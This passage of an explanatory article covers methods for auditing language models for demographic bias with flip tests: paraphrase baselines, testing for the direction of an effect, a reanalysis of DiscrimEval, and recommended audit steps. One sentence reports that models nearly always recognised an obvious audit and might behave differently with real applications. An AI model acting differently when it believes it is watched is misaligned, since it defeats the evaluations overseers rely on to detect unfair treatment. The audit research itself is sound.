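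Testers can also change an irrelevant personal detail. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried mentioning the patient's eye colour and, separately, an invented nationality, to see whether the model reacted to any new detail or to a rare word. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared the effect of changing race with that of changing a hobby. When two applications were otherwise identical, its five models rated them equal whichever detail differed. But the models nearly always identified an obvious audit, so they might behave differently with real applications. When ranking candidates side by side, they favoured whoever was listed first about as strongly as they favoured any demographic group. A tester who always listed the same group first could mistake this for bias, so testers should vary the order.

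A harmful effect can matter even if it is smaller than a model's general instability. Suppose paraphrasing raises half of all applicants' chances of a loan by 5 points and lowers the other half's by 5 points, while labelling applicants as members of group B lowers everyone's chances by 3 points. A test that ignores direction would not flag the label, because the paraphrase causes larger changes on average. But the label lowers group B's approval rate by 3 points, whereas the paraphrase leaves the average approval rate unchanged.

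This may have happened when Yang and colleagues reexamined DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to move a 50 percent chance to 73 percent. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. But the tests measured the size of each effect, not whether it consistently favoured one group, so they are weak evidence against a systematic bias.

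Subtracting a paraphrase effect can also remove part of the unfairness the test is meant to measure. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their style edits partly because researchers associate such language with underrepresented patients and with worse care. If a model gives worse advice to people who write hesitantly, and one group tends to write that way, the model's sensitivity to wording disadvantages that group. The disadvantage is no smaller if another rewording would have changed the advice just as much.

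### What an audit should report

The two papers support the following steps for a flip test on a language model:

1. Run both versions of every case several times, using the settings of the system that people will actually use. Mix the versions in random order and record the times, since a provider may update its model during the test.
2. Report the flip rate for each decision separately, next to the average floor of the two versions. A single figure for all decisions would hide differences such as the one between intensive care and controlled substances.
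3. Compare the attribute edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, and test the difference statistically.
4. Test for direction as well as size. The signed paired test needs only the decisions, and a regression can estimate the size of the effect if the model's probabilities are available.
5. Choose the number of cases from the smallest effect that would matter, and describe a nonsignificant result as a failure to detect an effect. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' simulations, 16 cases were almost never enough for the signed test to detect a shift of up to 10 points.
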